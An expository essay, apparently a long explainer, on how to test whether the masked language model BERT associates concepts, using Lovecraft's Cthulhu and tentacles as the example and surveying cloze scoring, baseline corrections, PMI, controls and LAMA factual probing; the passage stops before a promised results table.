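# Do language models encode associations between concepts? BERT, Cthulhu and the tests

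## What the claim says and how BERT fills in a blank

People sometimes say that BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, "knows" that Cthulhu goes with squids and tentacles. A language model is a program, fitted to a very large body of writing, that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. The claim is that BERT associates these concepts, meaning that a mention of one makes words for the other more likely. The obvious way to test this is a cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that linguists used on people long before anyone used it on software. The tester writes a sentence about Cthulhu, hides a word, and checks which words the model gives the highest probability in the gap.

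Cthulhu is a monster invented by the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft and described in *The Call of Cthulhu* (1928). It is a vast being from the stars that lies dreaming in a sunken stone city in the Pacific, until an earthquake lifts part of the city and some sailors let it out by opening a door. The narrator first sees it on a clay relief, where it has a "pulpy, tentacled head" and reminds him of an octopus, a dragon and a caricature of a man all at once. He later learns of a stone statuette with an octopus-like head and an idol in Sydney with the head of a cuttlefish. Squid appear only late in the story, when the carving on the door is called a "squid-dragon" and an "awful squid-head with writhing feelers" rises almost to the bowsprit of the sailors' ship as the monster chases it. "Octopus" therefore fits Lovecraft's description at least as well as "squid", and his usual word for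 the growths on the face is "feelers".

Either way, the link appears in print, in a story that people still read. The H.P. Lovecraft Archive traces the story from the magazine *Weird Tales* to current editions from Penguin and the Library of America. The BERT example is an illustration, not a reported result, since nobody appears to have published a measurement of it. The nearest work, *Simulating H.P. Lovecraft horror literature with the ChatGPT large language model* (2023), is about imitating his fiction.

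### From a sentence to a list of probabilities

Suppose the test sentence is "Cthulhu seized the sailors with its ____ and dragged them under". BERT processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave the model a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words have their own entries, while a rare name like Cthulhu is probably split into several pieces. The tester puts a special mask symbol in the gap. Each mask symbol stands for one token, so a word that the vocabulary holds only in pieces cannot fill a gap with one mask symbol, even if it fits the sentence well.

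The network then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two versions of BERT. To this it adds another vector that marks the token's position in the text. At this stage the vector at the gap contains nothing about Cthulhu, and it would be the same in a sentence about a plumber if the gap came at the same place.

Information reaches the gap through a mechanism called attention. From the vector at each position the network computes three shorter ones, known as the query, the key and the value. It takes the query at the gap and compares it with the key at every position by means of a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. It divides the results by the square root of the key's length, which keeps them in a workable range, and converts them into weights that add up to one. The output for the gap is the average of all the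 values under those weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the whole operation, for all positions at once, as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. If the query at the gap matches the keys for the pieces of "Cthulhu", then a good deal of what the network holds about that name flows into the gap. The smaller BERT runs twelve such comparisons side by side in each layer, passes the result through a further small network, and repeats this for twelve layers. It has about 110 million adjustable numbers, or weights, in all. The larger version has 24 layers and 340 million weights.

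After the last layer the vector at the gap meets the vocabulary. The network compares it with a stored vector for each of the 30,000 entries, and so obtains a raw score u for every one of them. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v))

with the sum running over every entry v. The probabilities add up to one, and none of them is ever exactly zero. "Tentacles" will therefore always have some probability in a sentence about Cthulhu, as will "marmalade". The entries also compete, so "tentacles" can lose ground merely because "claws" has gained some.

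*Estranged Predictions* (Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert, 2025) reprints a real output of this kind, from a project on how nineteenth-century authors wrote about machines. The original sentence asks why one should say that the machine does not live. With "machine" hidden, the project's model, tuned on historical text, ranked "man" first, with a score of 5.08, and "person" second, with 4.45. "Child", "king" and "patient" ranked lower. These are presumably the raw scores, since probabilities cannot exceed one. If so, the difference of 0.63 makes "man" about 1.9 times as probable as "person". "Machine" is not among the eight words the paper lists. The model ranks words for people highly because the phrase "does not live" favours living things.

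The sentence about the sailors has the same weakness. "Tentacles" would fit almost any sea monster, so a tester has to compare the word's score with its score in the same sentence without the name. It also wouldn't be the answer most faithful to Lovecraft's story, in which the monster's "flabby claws" sweep up three of the crew.

All of this depends on the weights, which start out random. To train them, Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens in each stretch of text for prediction. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with the mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because most of the text that people later give the model contains no mask symbols, and masking every chosen token would make the training text differ more from it. For each chosen position, the training program computes a loss, −log P(w), where P(w) is the probability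 the network gave to the original word w. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over about forty passes through the text. At the same time, it trains BERT to classify whether one passage really followed another.

If passages that mention Cthulhu often mention tentacles too, then weights that make "tentacles" more probable near "Cthulhu" will lower the loss, and training will tend to move towards them. Nobody enters a fact about Cthulhu. The weights stay fixed after training. The model encodes whatever they hold, as distinct from what it receives in the prompt, the text that a user gives it.

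BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words, 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia and 800 million from BooksCorpus. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, describe BooksCorpus as seven thousand novels typical of the commercial fiction of the early 2010s, including much romance and fantasy. Wikipedia has articles on both Lovecraft and Cthulhu, but it is unclear how often Cthulhu appears in the novels. According to Jurafsky and Martin, BooksCorpus is no longer used because of intellectual property concerns.

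### Hidden words and next words

BERT is a masked language model, which means it predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. People often mistakenly describe it as predicting the next word, which is what OpenAI's GPT models do, using only the words that come before. Even specialists blur this difference when they summarize. Roland and So write in their abstract that generative models are "simply next-word predictors" and then name BERT as the model they study, although the body of their essay explains the difference well.

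The difference inside the network is small. In a GPT model, attention excludes everything to the right. The program sets the comparison scores for later positions to minus infinity, and the softmax turns those into weights of zero. BERT omits that step. The difference matters a lot when writing test sentences, though. If the second word of "The tentacles of Cthulhu" is hidden, BERT can use "of Cthulhu" to predict it. A next-word predictor has only "The", which nearly any noun could follow, so a poor result wouldn't show anything about what the model has learned about Cthulhu. A sentence meant to test both kinds of model has to put the name before the gap.

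Jurafsky and Martin point out that people generally use masked models to label and classify text, not to write it. The well-known chatbots descend from next-word predictors, and far stronger models than BERT have followed since 2018. Llama 3, a next-word predictor that Jurafsky and Martin cite for comparison, has 405 billion weights, more than 3,600 times as many as the smaller BERT. BERT is still useful for a question like this one because its training text is known in outline and a university group can afford to train it again on a different mixture of text, as Roland and So did.

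### Four claims that people run together

McCormick (2020), who writes tutorials on machine learning, gave BERT a list of fill-in-the-blank trivia. BERT filled in "titanic" for James Cameron's best film and "a and ofs" for the drink in a well-known beer slogan. McCormick joked that BERT knows nothing about beer, but also concluded that it had picked up a lot of "world knowledge". Both statements move quickly, as people naturally do, from the words BERT filled in to what it knows. The remark about Cthulhu has at least four possible meanings, ranging from a claim about which words BERT fills in to a claim about what it knows.

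The claim may mean only that "Cthulhu" appears near "squid" or "tentacles" more often than chance would produce in BERT's training text, which consists of Wikipedia and some novels. Anyone who has the text can settle this by counting, without running BERT. It is very plausible whether or not Lovecraft's story itself was in the collection, because later writers repeat his descriptions.

Or it may mean that BERT's predictions reflect this pattern in the text. A good completion is some evidence for that, but a better test is to change the training text and see whether the predictions change too. In an example from Google PAIR, a research group at Google, BERT's probabilities for "he" and "she" differ between sentences about doctors and sentences about nurses. Zari, a model trained on sentences with the gendered words swapped, gives "he" and "she" equal probability for both professions. The swap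 did not change people's names, and the association between masculine names and doctors fell only slightly. These results are close to what one would expect if the associations came from the text. Roland and So's comparison of a BERT trained with novels and one trained without them is evidence of the same kind.

A more demanding reading is that BERT holds a link between the concepts that survives rewording. If the story's title appeared often enough in a model's training text, the model may well give "call" a high probability in "the ____ of Cthulhu". That would be evidence of a memorized phrase, not of a link between Cthulhu and its anatomy. A link between concepts should show up in many sentences with different structures, whether the name comes early or late, and for "octopus" as well as "squid". Several sets of experiments bear on whether BERT has such links. Apidianaki and Garí Soler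 (2021) tested whether it associates nouns with their typical properties, such as strawberries with red. *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (2022) reports that BERT and seven other models give related words more probability than unrelated ones even when both make the sentence nonsensical, which suggests that relatedness matters apart from how well a word fits. *Exploring Lexical Relations in BERT using Semantic Priming* reports a less encouraging result, that putting a related word before a sentence raised the probability of the target word only when the sentence itself did little to narrow down what could fill the blank.

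Words can also be linked for reasons that have little to do with the concept a tester has in mind. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features (recurring patterns of activity) inside language models, lists one in GPT-2 small, an early next-word predictor, that raises the scores of "Squid" and "tentacles" together. The top entry in the feature's word list is "Sponge", and the list also includes "Bubble" and the fragment "ikini", so the likely source is the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, which takes place in Bikini Bottom. Bao (2024), who uses BERT's gap-filling to measure associations, includes the specific relation between two things in the meaning of the term. Having a head like a squid's and fighting squids are different relations, and either could make "squid" more likely after "Cthulhu".

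Finally, the remark may be meant literally, that BERT knows something about Cthulhu, such as that it is a fictional being with a squid-like head but is not a squid. Evidence for this has to include cases where following an association would give a false answer. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) adapted tests from experiments on human language to find out what information BERT uses in its predictions, and the results bear on this claim as well as on rewording. But part of the disagreement is over what knowing requires, and more test sentences will not settle that. In the discussion of *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything*, an online essay about a model from the same period that predicts the next word, one sceptic objected that the model cannot abstract what it reads into concepts. Another participant wanted to ask which capabilities and internal structures the model has instead of whether it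 "understands" or "doesn't understand". Researchers can study that question by altering a network's internal activity and checking whether its predictions change.

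## A controlled test of the Cthulhu example

The quickest way to test the claim is to check whether BERT ranks "tentacles" first in the sentence "Cthulhu has many ____", but it could do so for reasons unrelated to Cthulhu. "Many" calls for a plural, which all but rules out most of the vocabulary, whatever name comes before it. Among plurals, "has many" suits things that come in large numbers, as tentacles do. Common words also tend to get a higher probability in any sentence. "Tentacles" isn't a common word, so this probably lowers its ranking, but it can still distort a comparison with a word like "arms".

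The sentence around a blank can determine much of a model's answer, even when no name is given. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, took sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ____", replaced the name with a second blank, and compared the larger BERT's predictions with and without the name. For more than half of the 41 kinds of fact they covered, the two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.6. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports that the smaller BERT gave "Christian" a probability as high as 90% in a sentence about being affiliated with the ____ religion, with no person named. If a tester then added a bishop's name and got "Christian", the result would be very weak evidence that the model associates that name with Christianity.

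### Correcting for the sentence

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, worked out how to compare a word's probability with and without a cue, in order to measure gender stereotypes in BERT. They took the probability of "he" in "____ is a programmer", then its probability in the first gap of "____ is a ____", where BERT has no occupation to go on. The log of the ratio is the baseline-corrected score (they call it the increased log probability score). For Cthulhu it becomes

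score = log [ P(tentacles | Cthulhu has many ____) / P(tentacles | ____ has many ____) ]

where both probabilities refer to the last gap. The score is zero if the name makes no difference, positive if the name makes "tentacles" more likely, and negative if it makes it less likely.

The numbers in the next few paragraphs are invented to show the arithmetic and do not come from BERT. Suppose "tentacles" has a probability of 0.06 after "Cthulhu has many" and 0.002 when a blank replaces the name. The name multiplies the probability by 30, so the score is the natural log of 30, or 3.4. Suppose also that "names" has a probability of 0.09 with Cthulhu and 0.06 without. "Names" would rank above "tentacles" and the naive test would fail, even though "names" scores only 0.4. The naive test can also pass when the name has little effect. If "tentacles" ranked first with a probability of 0.06 but already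 had 0.05 without the name, it would score only 0.2, and its rank would be due almost entirely to the rest of the sentence.

The correction can itself be misleading for very rare words. A word whose probability rises from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred thousand scores 6.9, twice as much as "tentacles" in the example, though BERT would still hardly ever fill it in. The raw probabilities are therefore worth reporting next to the scores.

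Kurita and colleagues checked their method on word lists from research on people's automatic associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. They compared the scores of two targets, such as "flower" and "insect", and found statistically significant associations in all five categories they tried. An older method, which compares the directions of the words' vectors, detected none in BERT at the same threshold. The score can therefore detect ordinary associations, including some as harmless as the one between Cthulhu and squid.

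### Pointwise mutual information

The same ratio has a longer history in the study of word counts. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x; y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ] = log [ P(x | y) / P(x) ]

According to Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, computational linguists have used it this way since a 1989 paper by Church and Hanks, who called it "word association".

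In an invented collection of a million passages, 100 mention Cthulhu, 1,000 mention squid and 10 mention both. Squid appears in 10% of the Cthulhu passages but only 0.1% of all passages, a ratio of 100 and a PMI of 4.6. Cthulhu appears in 1% of the squid passages and 0.01% of all passages, which is also a ratio of 100. PMI is always symmetric, so it doesn't show that a Cthulhu passage here is ten times as likely to mention squid as a squid passage is to mention Cthulhu.

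Hoover and colleagues computed the ratio with BERT instead of counts. They blanked out "realistic" in the sentence "That theory is realistic" and compared the probability BERT gave it when "theory" was visible with the probability when "theory" was blanked out too. This is the baseline-corrected score for one particular sentence. Unlike PMI, it also depends on the other words in the sentence, and it can change if BERT predicts "theory" from "realistic" instead, because BERT's training doesn't require the two scores to match. Counting passages tests the claim about BERT's training text, and the score tests the claim about its predictions. If Cthulhu and tentacles had a high PMI in the training text but a score near zero in BERT, the likely explanation would be that BERT had not learned the pattern or that the test sentence was bad.

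Their results also give a reason to control for the name's position in the sentence. They used the scores to draw links between the words of each sentence and compared these with the grammatical links marked by linguists. The larger BERT recovered 81% of the links between neighbouring words but only 13% of those between words further apart, where random linking recovered 10%. This test concerned grammar rather than associations between concepts, but distance clearly has a large effect on scores of this kind. A tester who compares Cthulhu with another monster should therefore place the two names equally far from the gap.

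### Other monsters, other body parts, made-up names

Replacing "Cthulhu" with a blank also removes the information that the sentence is about a creature. "____ has many ____" could be about a company, a city or a theory, so the name of almost any creature would make body parts more likely than the blank does. Kurita and colleagues' results have a similar problem. In their test, 80.0% of a list of positive character traits and 78.9% of a list of negative ones had a stronger association with the male pronoun than with the female one. Because the results for opposite lists are so similar, much of the association probably reflects a general tilt towards "he" in sentences that describe a person, which the correction did not remove.

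The obvious control is to replace "Cthulhu" in the sentence with the names of other monsters. Dracula is also a famous horror character, and Godzilla is also huge and comes out of the sea, but neither has tentacles. A stricter control would be another of Lovecraft's beings, such as Nyarlathotep. If that name raised the probability of "tentacles" as much as "Cthulhu" did, the model might associate tentacles with Lovecraft's fiction in general.

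BERT may also respond to the spelling of a name. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers depended on surface forms, and a strange name full of consonants could suggest a monster, and so tentacles, even to a model whose training data never mentioned Cthulhu. Made-up names can test for this. They should resemble Cthulhu in length and strangeness, but not so closely that BERT could treat them as misspellings. They should also keep to ordinary letters, because an unfamiliar character can make BERT's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, mark the whole word as unknown. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* explains that this happens when the tokenizer cannot build the word from pieces in its vocabulary.

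Other body parts are needed as well, in case "Cthulhu" raises all of them. They have to be parts that Cthulhu lacks. "Claws" would be a bad choice, because Lovecraft gives the monster claws, but "fangs" will do, and Dracula has them. Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers throughout and "Vorthag" as a made-up name:

| Subject of "____ has many ____" | P(tentacles) | Score | P(fangs) | Score |
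|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.002 | – | 0.001 | – |
| Cthulhu | 0.060 | 3.4 | 0.003 | 1.1 |
| Dracula | 0.002 | 0.0 | 0.012 | 2.5 |
| Godzilla | 0.004 | 0.7 | 0.004 | 1.4 |
| Vorthag | 0.020 | 2.3 | 0.004 | 1.4 |

Cthulhu scores 3.4, higher than Dracula and Godzilla, but the made-up name Vorthag scores 2.3. Only the difference of 1.1, a factor of three, depends on the name being Cthulhu rather than any odd name. Without Vorthag, a tester would have greatly overestimated the strength of BERT's association.

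A single figure can combine the scores for two names and two body parts. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) illustrates the calculation with "orchid" and "termite". It takes the difference between their corrected scores in a sentence about something filthy, then subtracts the same difference for something pleasurable. For Cthulhu and Dracula, this gives (3.4 − 1.1) − (0.0 − 2.5) = 4.8. The subtraction cancels out any general preference for "tentacles" over "fangs" in this sentence, and any tendency of one name to raise both words' scores equally. Replacing Dracula with the made-up name Vorthag gives only 1.4, so I would treat the comparison with Vorthag as the more important one.

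### More than one phrasing

The wording of a single sentence can favour one pairing of name and body part over another. For example, "Dracula has many fangs" is an odd thing to write, since vampires usually have two. Arithmetic on that sentence alone cannot correct this. The differences between phrasings can be very large. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) replaced the subject of test sentences with meaningless tokens and recorded the probabilities of possible answers. For one kind of fact, the probability of "science" averaged 8.30% over all the phrasings, but reached 52.79% in a phrasing about containing something "as one of its elements".

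A fairer test of Cthulhu would include sentences such as "The sailors saw Cthulhu and its ____" and "Cthulhu wrapped its ____ around the ship". Little besides "tentacles" or "arms" fits the second sentence, so those words will have a high baseline probability, and the name can raise it only slightly. Sentences about Cthulhu's head or face could use "squid" and "octopus" as the target words. Every sentence has to be grammatical with every name in the comparison. Kurita and colleagues found that many of their original word lists made the sentences ungrammatical, which lowered the probabilities, so they switched to common words like "flower" and "she" to get steadier results.

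*Hurtful Words* (2020) shows how to draw a conclusion from a set of phrasings. It used the same kind of score on a model of medical text, with template sentences that allowed for different clinicians' shorthand, and compared male and female words with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between paired scores by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. The Cthulhu test would need at least six phrasings to get a two-sided p-value below 0.05, because with five the smallest possible value is 0.0625, even if every phrasing favours Cthulhu. *Hurtful Words* also warns that a significant score need not mean unintended bias, since some diseases are more common in one sex. The Cthulhu test is meant to find a real pattern in the training text, but significance alone would not show whether that pattern came from Lovecraft, a game or a cartoon.

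### The reverse direction and names in pieces

If BERT links the two concepts, a mention of squid should also make Cthulhu more likely. A tester could use "The monster with the head of a squid was ____" and compare it with the same sentence with "bull" in place of "squid", which should favour the Minotaur. Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, scored associations between everyday things in both directions, including parts and wholes, such as a refrigerator compartment and a fridge. They expected the strength of a link to depend on its direction, with "fridge" pointing to "kitchen" more strongly than "kitchen" points to "fridge". So a weaker link from squid to Cthulhu than from Cthulhu to squid would not be surprising and would not refute the claim.

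The harder problem is that the tokenizer probably splits "Cthulhu" into several tokens. *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019), which studies multilingual BERT, describes how the tokenizer favours longer pieces and how the vocabulary marks those that continue a word. When the name is only a cue, the split does little harm, because BERT can use all the pieces in the sentence. For the baseline, though, the tester has to decide whether to hide the name behind one blank or one for each piece, and three blanks in a row are evidence of a long or unusual name. Names with different numbers of pieces then have different baselines. One way to avoid needing a baseline is to compare two names directly, by taking the log of the ratio of P(tentacles | Cthulhu has many ____) to P(tentacles | Dracula has many ____).

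In the reverse direction, the name itself has to fill the gap, and BERT has no single probability for it. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes how to score a whole sentence by hiding each token in turn, leaving the others visible, and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that this method greatly overrates words split into several tokens. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and "so" is easy to predict when "uven" and "ir" are visible, however unlikely the word "souvenir" is in the sentence.

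Their solution is to hide the piece in question together with all the later pieces of the same word. If a name has the pieces c₁, c₂ and c₃, its probability in a sentence s is

P(c₁ | s) × P(c₂ | s, c₁) × P(c₃ | s, c₁, c₂)

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that these are 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.9 in the sentence about the squid's head. Their product is nine in ten million. If hiding "squid" cuts the first factor to 0.00001 and leaves the others unchanged, the score is the log of 10, or 2.3. The older method could easily miss this effect because it leaves the other two pieces visible. Each piece might then have a probability near 0.9 whether or not the sentence mentions a squid, and the score would be near zero.

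Kauf and Ivanova tested their version on simple sentences in which BERT splits about a fifth of the words. It restored the expected pattern of higher scores for more frequent words, which the original method had largely lost. Hiding every piece of the word at once also helped, but penalized split words too heavily. Their method still fixes the number of pieces in advance, so it compares Cthulhu only with names that split into the same number of pieces. They also point out that synonyms such as "computer" and "laptop" split the probability. For the forward test, it would be sensible to add the probabilities of "tentacles", "feelers" and perhaps "arms" before taking the ratio.

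*AmchiBias* (2026) uses the same scoring method to measure stereotypes about groups in Goa, in English and Konkani. A model might show no preference between two sentences because it has learned no stereotype, or because it handles the language too badly to tell them apart. *AmchiBias* therefore also measures whether each model prefers meaningful sentences to anomalous ones. A model that can't distinguish them scores near 50. A similar check would be useful for the Cthulhu test, because if BERT associated tentacles no more strongly with Cthulhu than with Dracula, the reason might be that it can't complete any sentence about Cthulhu sensibly.

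### Paired sentences in practice

Google PAIR's interactive page comparing BERT with Zari lets visitors contrast two slightly different sentences and see which words gain or lose probability. It uses a version of the larger BERT. In sentences about what people buy, cattle and horses rank high for one American state, while likely words for New York include clothes, books and art. BERT also predicts earlier birth years for people named Elsie than for people named Lauren, and Elsies are in fact more likely to be older.

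BERT's top predictions for birth year include 1800, 1900 and 2000, although people are no more likely to be born in those years. Google PAIR attributes this to the frequency of round numbers in the training text. This bias would affect a test that looked only at the most likely year for Elsie. Comparing the predictions for two names largely removes it, because it affects both.

Google PAIR also found a limit to the method. When it put a year at the start of sentences about jobs and changed that year from 1908 to 2018, the gap between BERT's predictions for "he" and "she" shrank by about the same amount for every job. The real changes varied much more between jobs. Accounting, for example, went from mostly men to mostly women. Google PAIR suggests that too little training data, the size of the model or the coarseness of the method could be the cause. A similar test might show that BERT associates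 sea monsters with tentacles and vampires with fangs, but still be too coarse to show whether it distinguishes Cthulhu from a giant octopus.

The few sentence pairs on the page are demonstrations and cannot replace the controls described above. *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) presents a tool that makes larger comparisons easier. The user writes several sentences with a gap, lists the subjects to put into each, and sees the predictions together, so a word that appears for only one subject or phrasing is easy to notice.

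### Results for and against

These results would support the claim that BERT associates Cthulhu with tentacles or squid:

- "Cthulhu" raises "tentacles" more than Dracula, Godzilla and a range of made-up names do, and raises "fangs" much less.
- The difference holds across most phrasings, and "squid" and "octopus" show it too in sentences about the head.
- The head of a squid raises "Cthulhu" more than the head of a bull does. This would strengthen the case, but the claim could survive without it.

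These would count against it:

- Made-up names raise "tentacles" as much as "Cthulhu" does.
- The effect appears in only one or two phrasings, or "Cthulhu" raises every body part by about the same amount.
- "Cthulhu" makes no difference to "tentacles" in any phrasing, even though BERT completes other sentences about Cthulhu sensibly.

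## Asking BERT for facts and everyday associations

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a test made up of tens of thousands of fill-in-the-blank sentences similar to "Cthulhu has many ____", including "Birds have ____". The paper used LAMA to test whether a language model such as BERT could serve as a knowledge base, a database that holds facts in a fixed form. BERT did surprisingly well, and researchers then disputed how much it had learned the facts and how much it was guessing. Most of the dispute concerns birthplaces and manufacturers, but several of the arguments also apply to what BERT associates with Cthulhu.

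### From facts to sentences with gaps

A knowledge base stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For most of LAMA, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They filled in the subject, hid the object and had the model rank candidate words for the gap. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it predicts the hidden object.

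The facts came from four sources. Google-RE contains facts extracted from Wikipedia by hand, and LAMA uses its places and dates of birth and its places of death. T-REx covers 41 relations from the database Wikidata, such as capitals, official languages and manufacturers, with up to 1,000 facts for each. ConceptNet is a collection of everyday knowledge, such as what ravens can do and what ponds are for. SQuAD is a set of reading comprehension questions, and Petroni and colleagues rewrote 305 of them as statements, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ____".

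Every answer had to be a single token, because producing longer answers would have required extra settings that could obscure what the model had learned. The test also compared BERT with other models, so the candidate answers were limited to about 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared. Subjects could be any length, so "Cthulhu" could be a subject, but "tentacles" could be an answer only if the shared list included it as a single token.

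The main measure is precision at 1, the percentage of facts for which the right word ranks first. One baseline always gives the most frequent answer for the relation, such as the commonest birthplace. It takes this answer from the test data, so no other fixed answer could do better. A second rival, for Google-RE and T-REx, is a relation extractor, a program trained to pull triples out of text. It received Wikipedia sentences expressing the facts, and the version below also had generous help in matching names. For SQuAD the rival is DrQA, which searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer from the articles it finds. The larger BERT scored as follows, in percent:

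| Source | Facts | Most frequent answer | Rival system | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | 37.5 | 17.4 |

These average scores were striking in 2019 because BERT roughly matched a system that was given the relevant sentences. But accuracy varied widely between relations. BERT-large got 74.5% on capitals, where subjects and objects pair one to one, but only 24.3% on relations such as shared borders, where each can pair with several others. On dates of birth it got 1.4%, less than the 1.9% for always giving the same year.

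Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Its training text included Wikipedia, so it could have learned to associate subjects with objects from co-occurrence alone. That is an objection to claims that BERT understands facts, but such an association is close to what a tester hopes to find when checking whether BERT associates Cthulhu with tentacles.

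### Birds have feathers

The ConceptNet part comes closest to "Cthulhu has tentacles". It uses existing sentences instead of a template for each relation. ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of everyday statements written by people. Petroni and colleagues looked there for a sentence containing both the subject and the object, then hid the object and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

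For "Ravens can ____", BERT-large ranked the expected answer, "fly", first. For "Birds have ____", it ranked the expected "feathers" third, with a probability of about 0.04, behind "wings" at 0.17 and "nests" at 0.05. For "A pond is for ____", it ranked "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing" ahead of the expected "fish". These answers are reasonable, and most are good evidence of an association between the concepts.

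So 19.2% probably understates what BERT had learned about everyday things. Petroni and colleagues removed other recorded answers from the ranking, but nobody can record everything that birds have. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Common Sense Beyond English*, using "legs" and "eyes" as examples, and propose ranking whole sentences instead. Their test takes a true statement from the same collection and changes a few words to make four less plausible ones. For example, "The effect of reading the news is learning about the world" competes with a version about tracking a dragon. Multilingual BERT gave the true English sentence the highest score 63.6% of the time, and the large version of XLM-R, a later masked language model, did so 90.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the scores come from hiding one token at a time, so they share that method's bias towards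 words split into several pieces.

The 19.2% score may also overstate how well BERT-large associates concepts, because LAMA has no version of the ConceptNet sentences with the subject hidden. "Joke would make you want to ____" leaves few options even without the word "joke", and BERT-large ranked "laugh" third, after "cry" and "die". The most-frequent-answer baseline does not control for this, because it gives one answer for a whole relation, while each ConceptNet sentence has its own wording and clues. Some of the gap between the baseline's 4.8% and BERT-large's 19.2% must come from those clues.

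Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT-large's accuracy on the T-REx facts rose with the number of times the object appeared in the training text, but not with the number of times the subject did. If the same is true of monsters, the rarity of "tentacles" could be a bigger obstacle than the rarity of "Cthulhu". Accuracy also rose with the similarity between the subject's and object's vectors in a separate language tool. That would be expected if BERT relied partly on general relatedness, though a correlation can't establish that it did.

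### Better prompts and the lower bound

Some of the templates were badly worded. The one for citizenship was "[S] is [O] citizen", which calls for a word like "Norwegian", but the answer key has country names like "Norway". Cao and colleagues report that this template scored 0%, while "[S] returned to [O]" scored 43.6% on the same facts. Petroni and colleagues knew that other wordings could do better, so they argued that their scores were a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains.

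In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound. They pointed out that a model might have learned Barack Obama's birthplace from a sentence beginning "The birth place of Barack Obama is" and still fail on "Barack Obama was born in". To get more prompts, they searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and used the words linking them, and they paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. They then used a separate set of facts to choose the best prompts and decide how much weight to give each.

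The best single prompts raised the smaller BERT's score on T-REx from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination raised it to 39.6%. A one-word change, from "plays in" to "plays at" in a sentence about sports positions, added 23.2 percentage points. Counting a fact as known if any of the prompts succeeded gave a score of 52.6%, although trying many prompts also makes a lucky guess more likely. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* later found, similarly, that a wider range of prompts drew more facts out of models than the best single template did.

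Jiang and colleagues also noticed that the scoring rewarded common answers. More than half of the people in the native-language questions spoke French, so a prompt could score well by making "French" a likely answer. When they recalculated accuracy with each distinct answer counting equally, the most-frequent-answer baseline fell from 22.0% to 2.2%. The original prompts scored 22.8% and the best combination 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points instead of 8.5. The gain may have shrunk partly because they had optimized the combination's weights for the ordinary score. It could also be that the new prompts were partly just better at producing common answers.

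### Prompts that learn the answers

In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a program to write the prompts. The program puts five or seven placeholder tokens between the subject and the gap, then uses known facts to improve them. For each placeholder, it computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the token's vector would most increase the log probability of the right answers. It takes the dot product of this gradient with every vector in the vocabulary, tries the words with the highest results, and keeps the best. Many rounds of this produced prompts such as "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ____", meant to elicit the instrument Overton played. These prompts make little sense to a reader, but they raised the smaller BERT's score to 43.3%. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than people had thought.

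Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. Their method, OptiPrompt, reached 48.6% by adjusting the prompt's vectors directly. But they questioned whether the extra correct answers came from BERT.

Some of LAMA's answers can be learned from the facts used to tune the prompts, even though none of those facts appear in LAMA, because facts of the same kind follow patterns. In one relation, 72% of the places were in Antarctica. A simple classifier that counted words in the training facts, without using a language model, got 24.6% of LAMA right. For instance, it learned that organizations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

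Prompts can also pick up such patterns. Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts on a network with BERT's design but random weights, which had not been trained on any facts. Prompts tuned with the OptiPrompt method still produced some right answers. Those tuned with AutoPrompt produced none, but on the real BERT, AutoPrompt's prompt for positions people had held produced "bishop" for every person in the test.

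To estimate how much this mattered, they divided LAMA in two. The "easy" facts were those that the word-counting classifier, or a version of BERT retrained from random weights or random token vectors, could predict from the training facts. The rest were "hard". The smaller BERT's scores, in percent, were:

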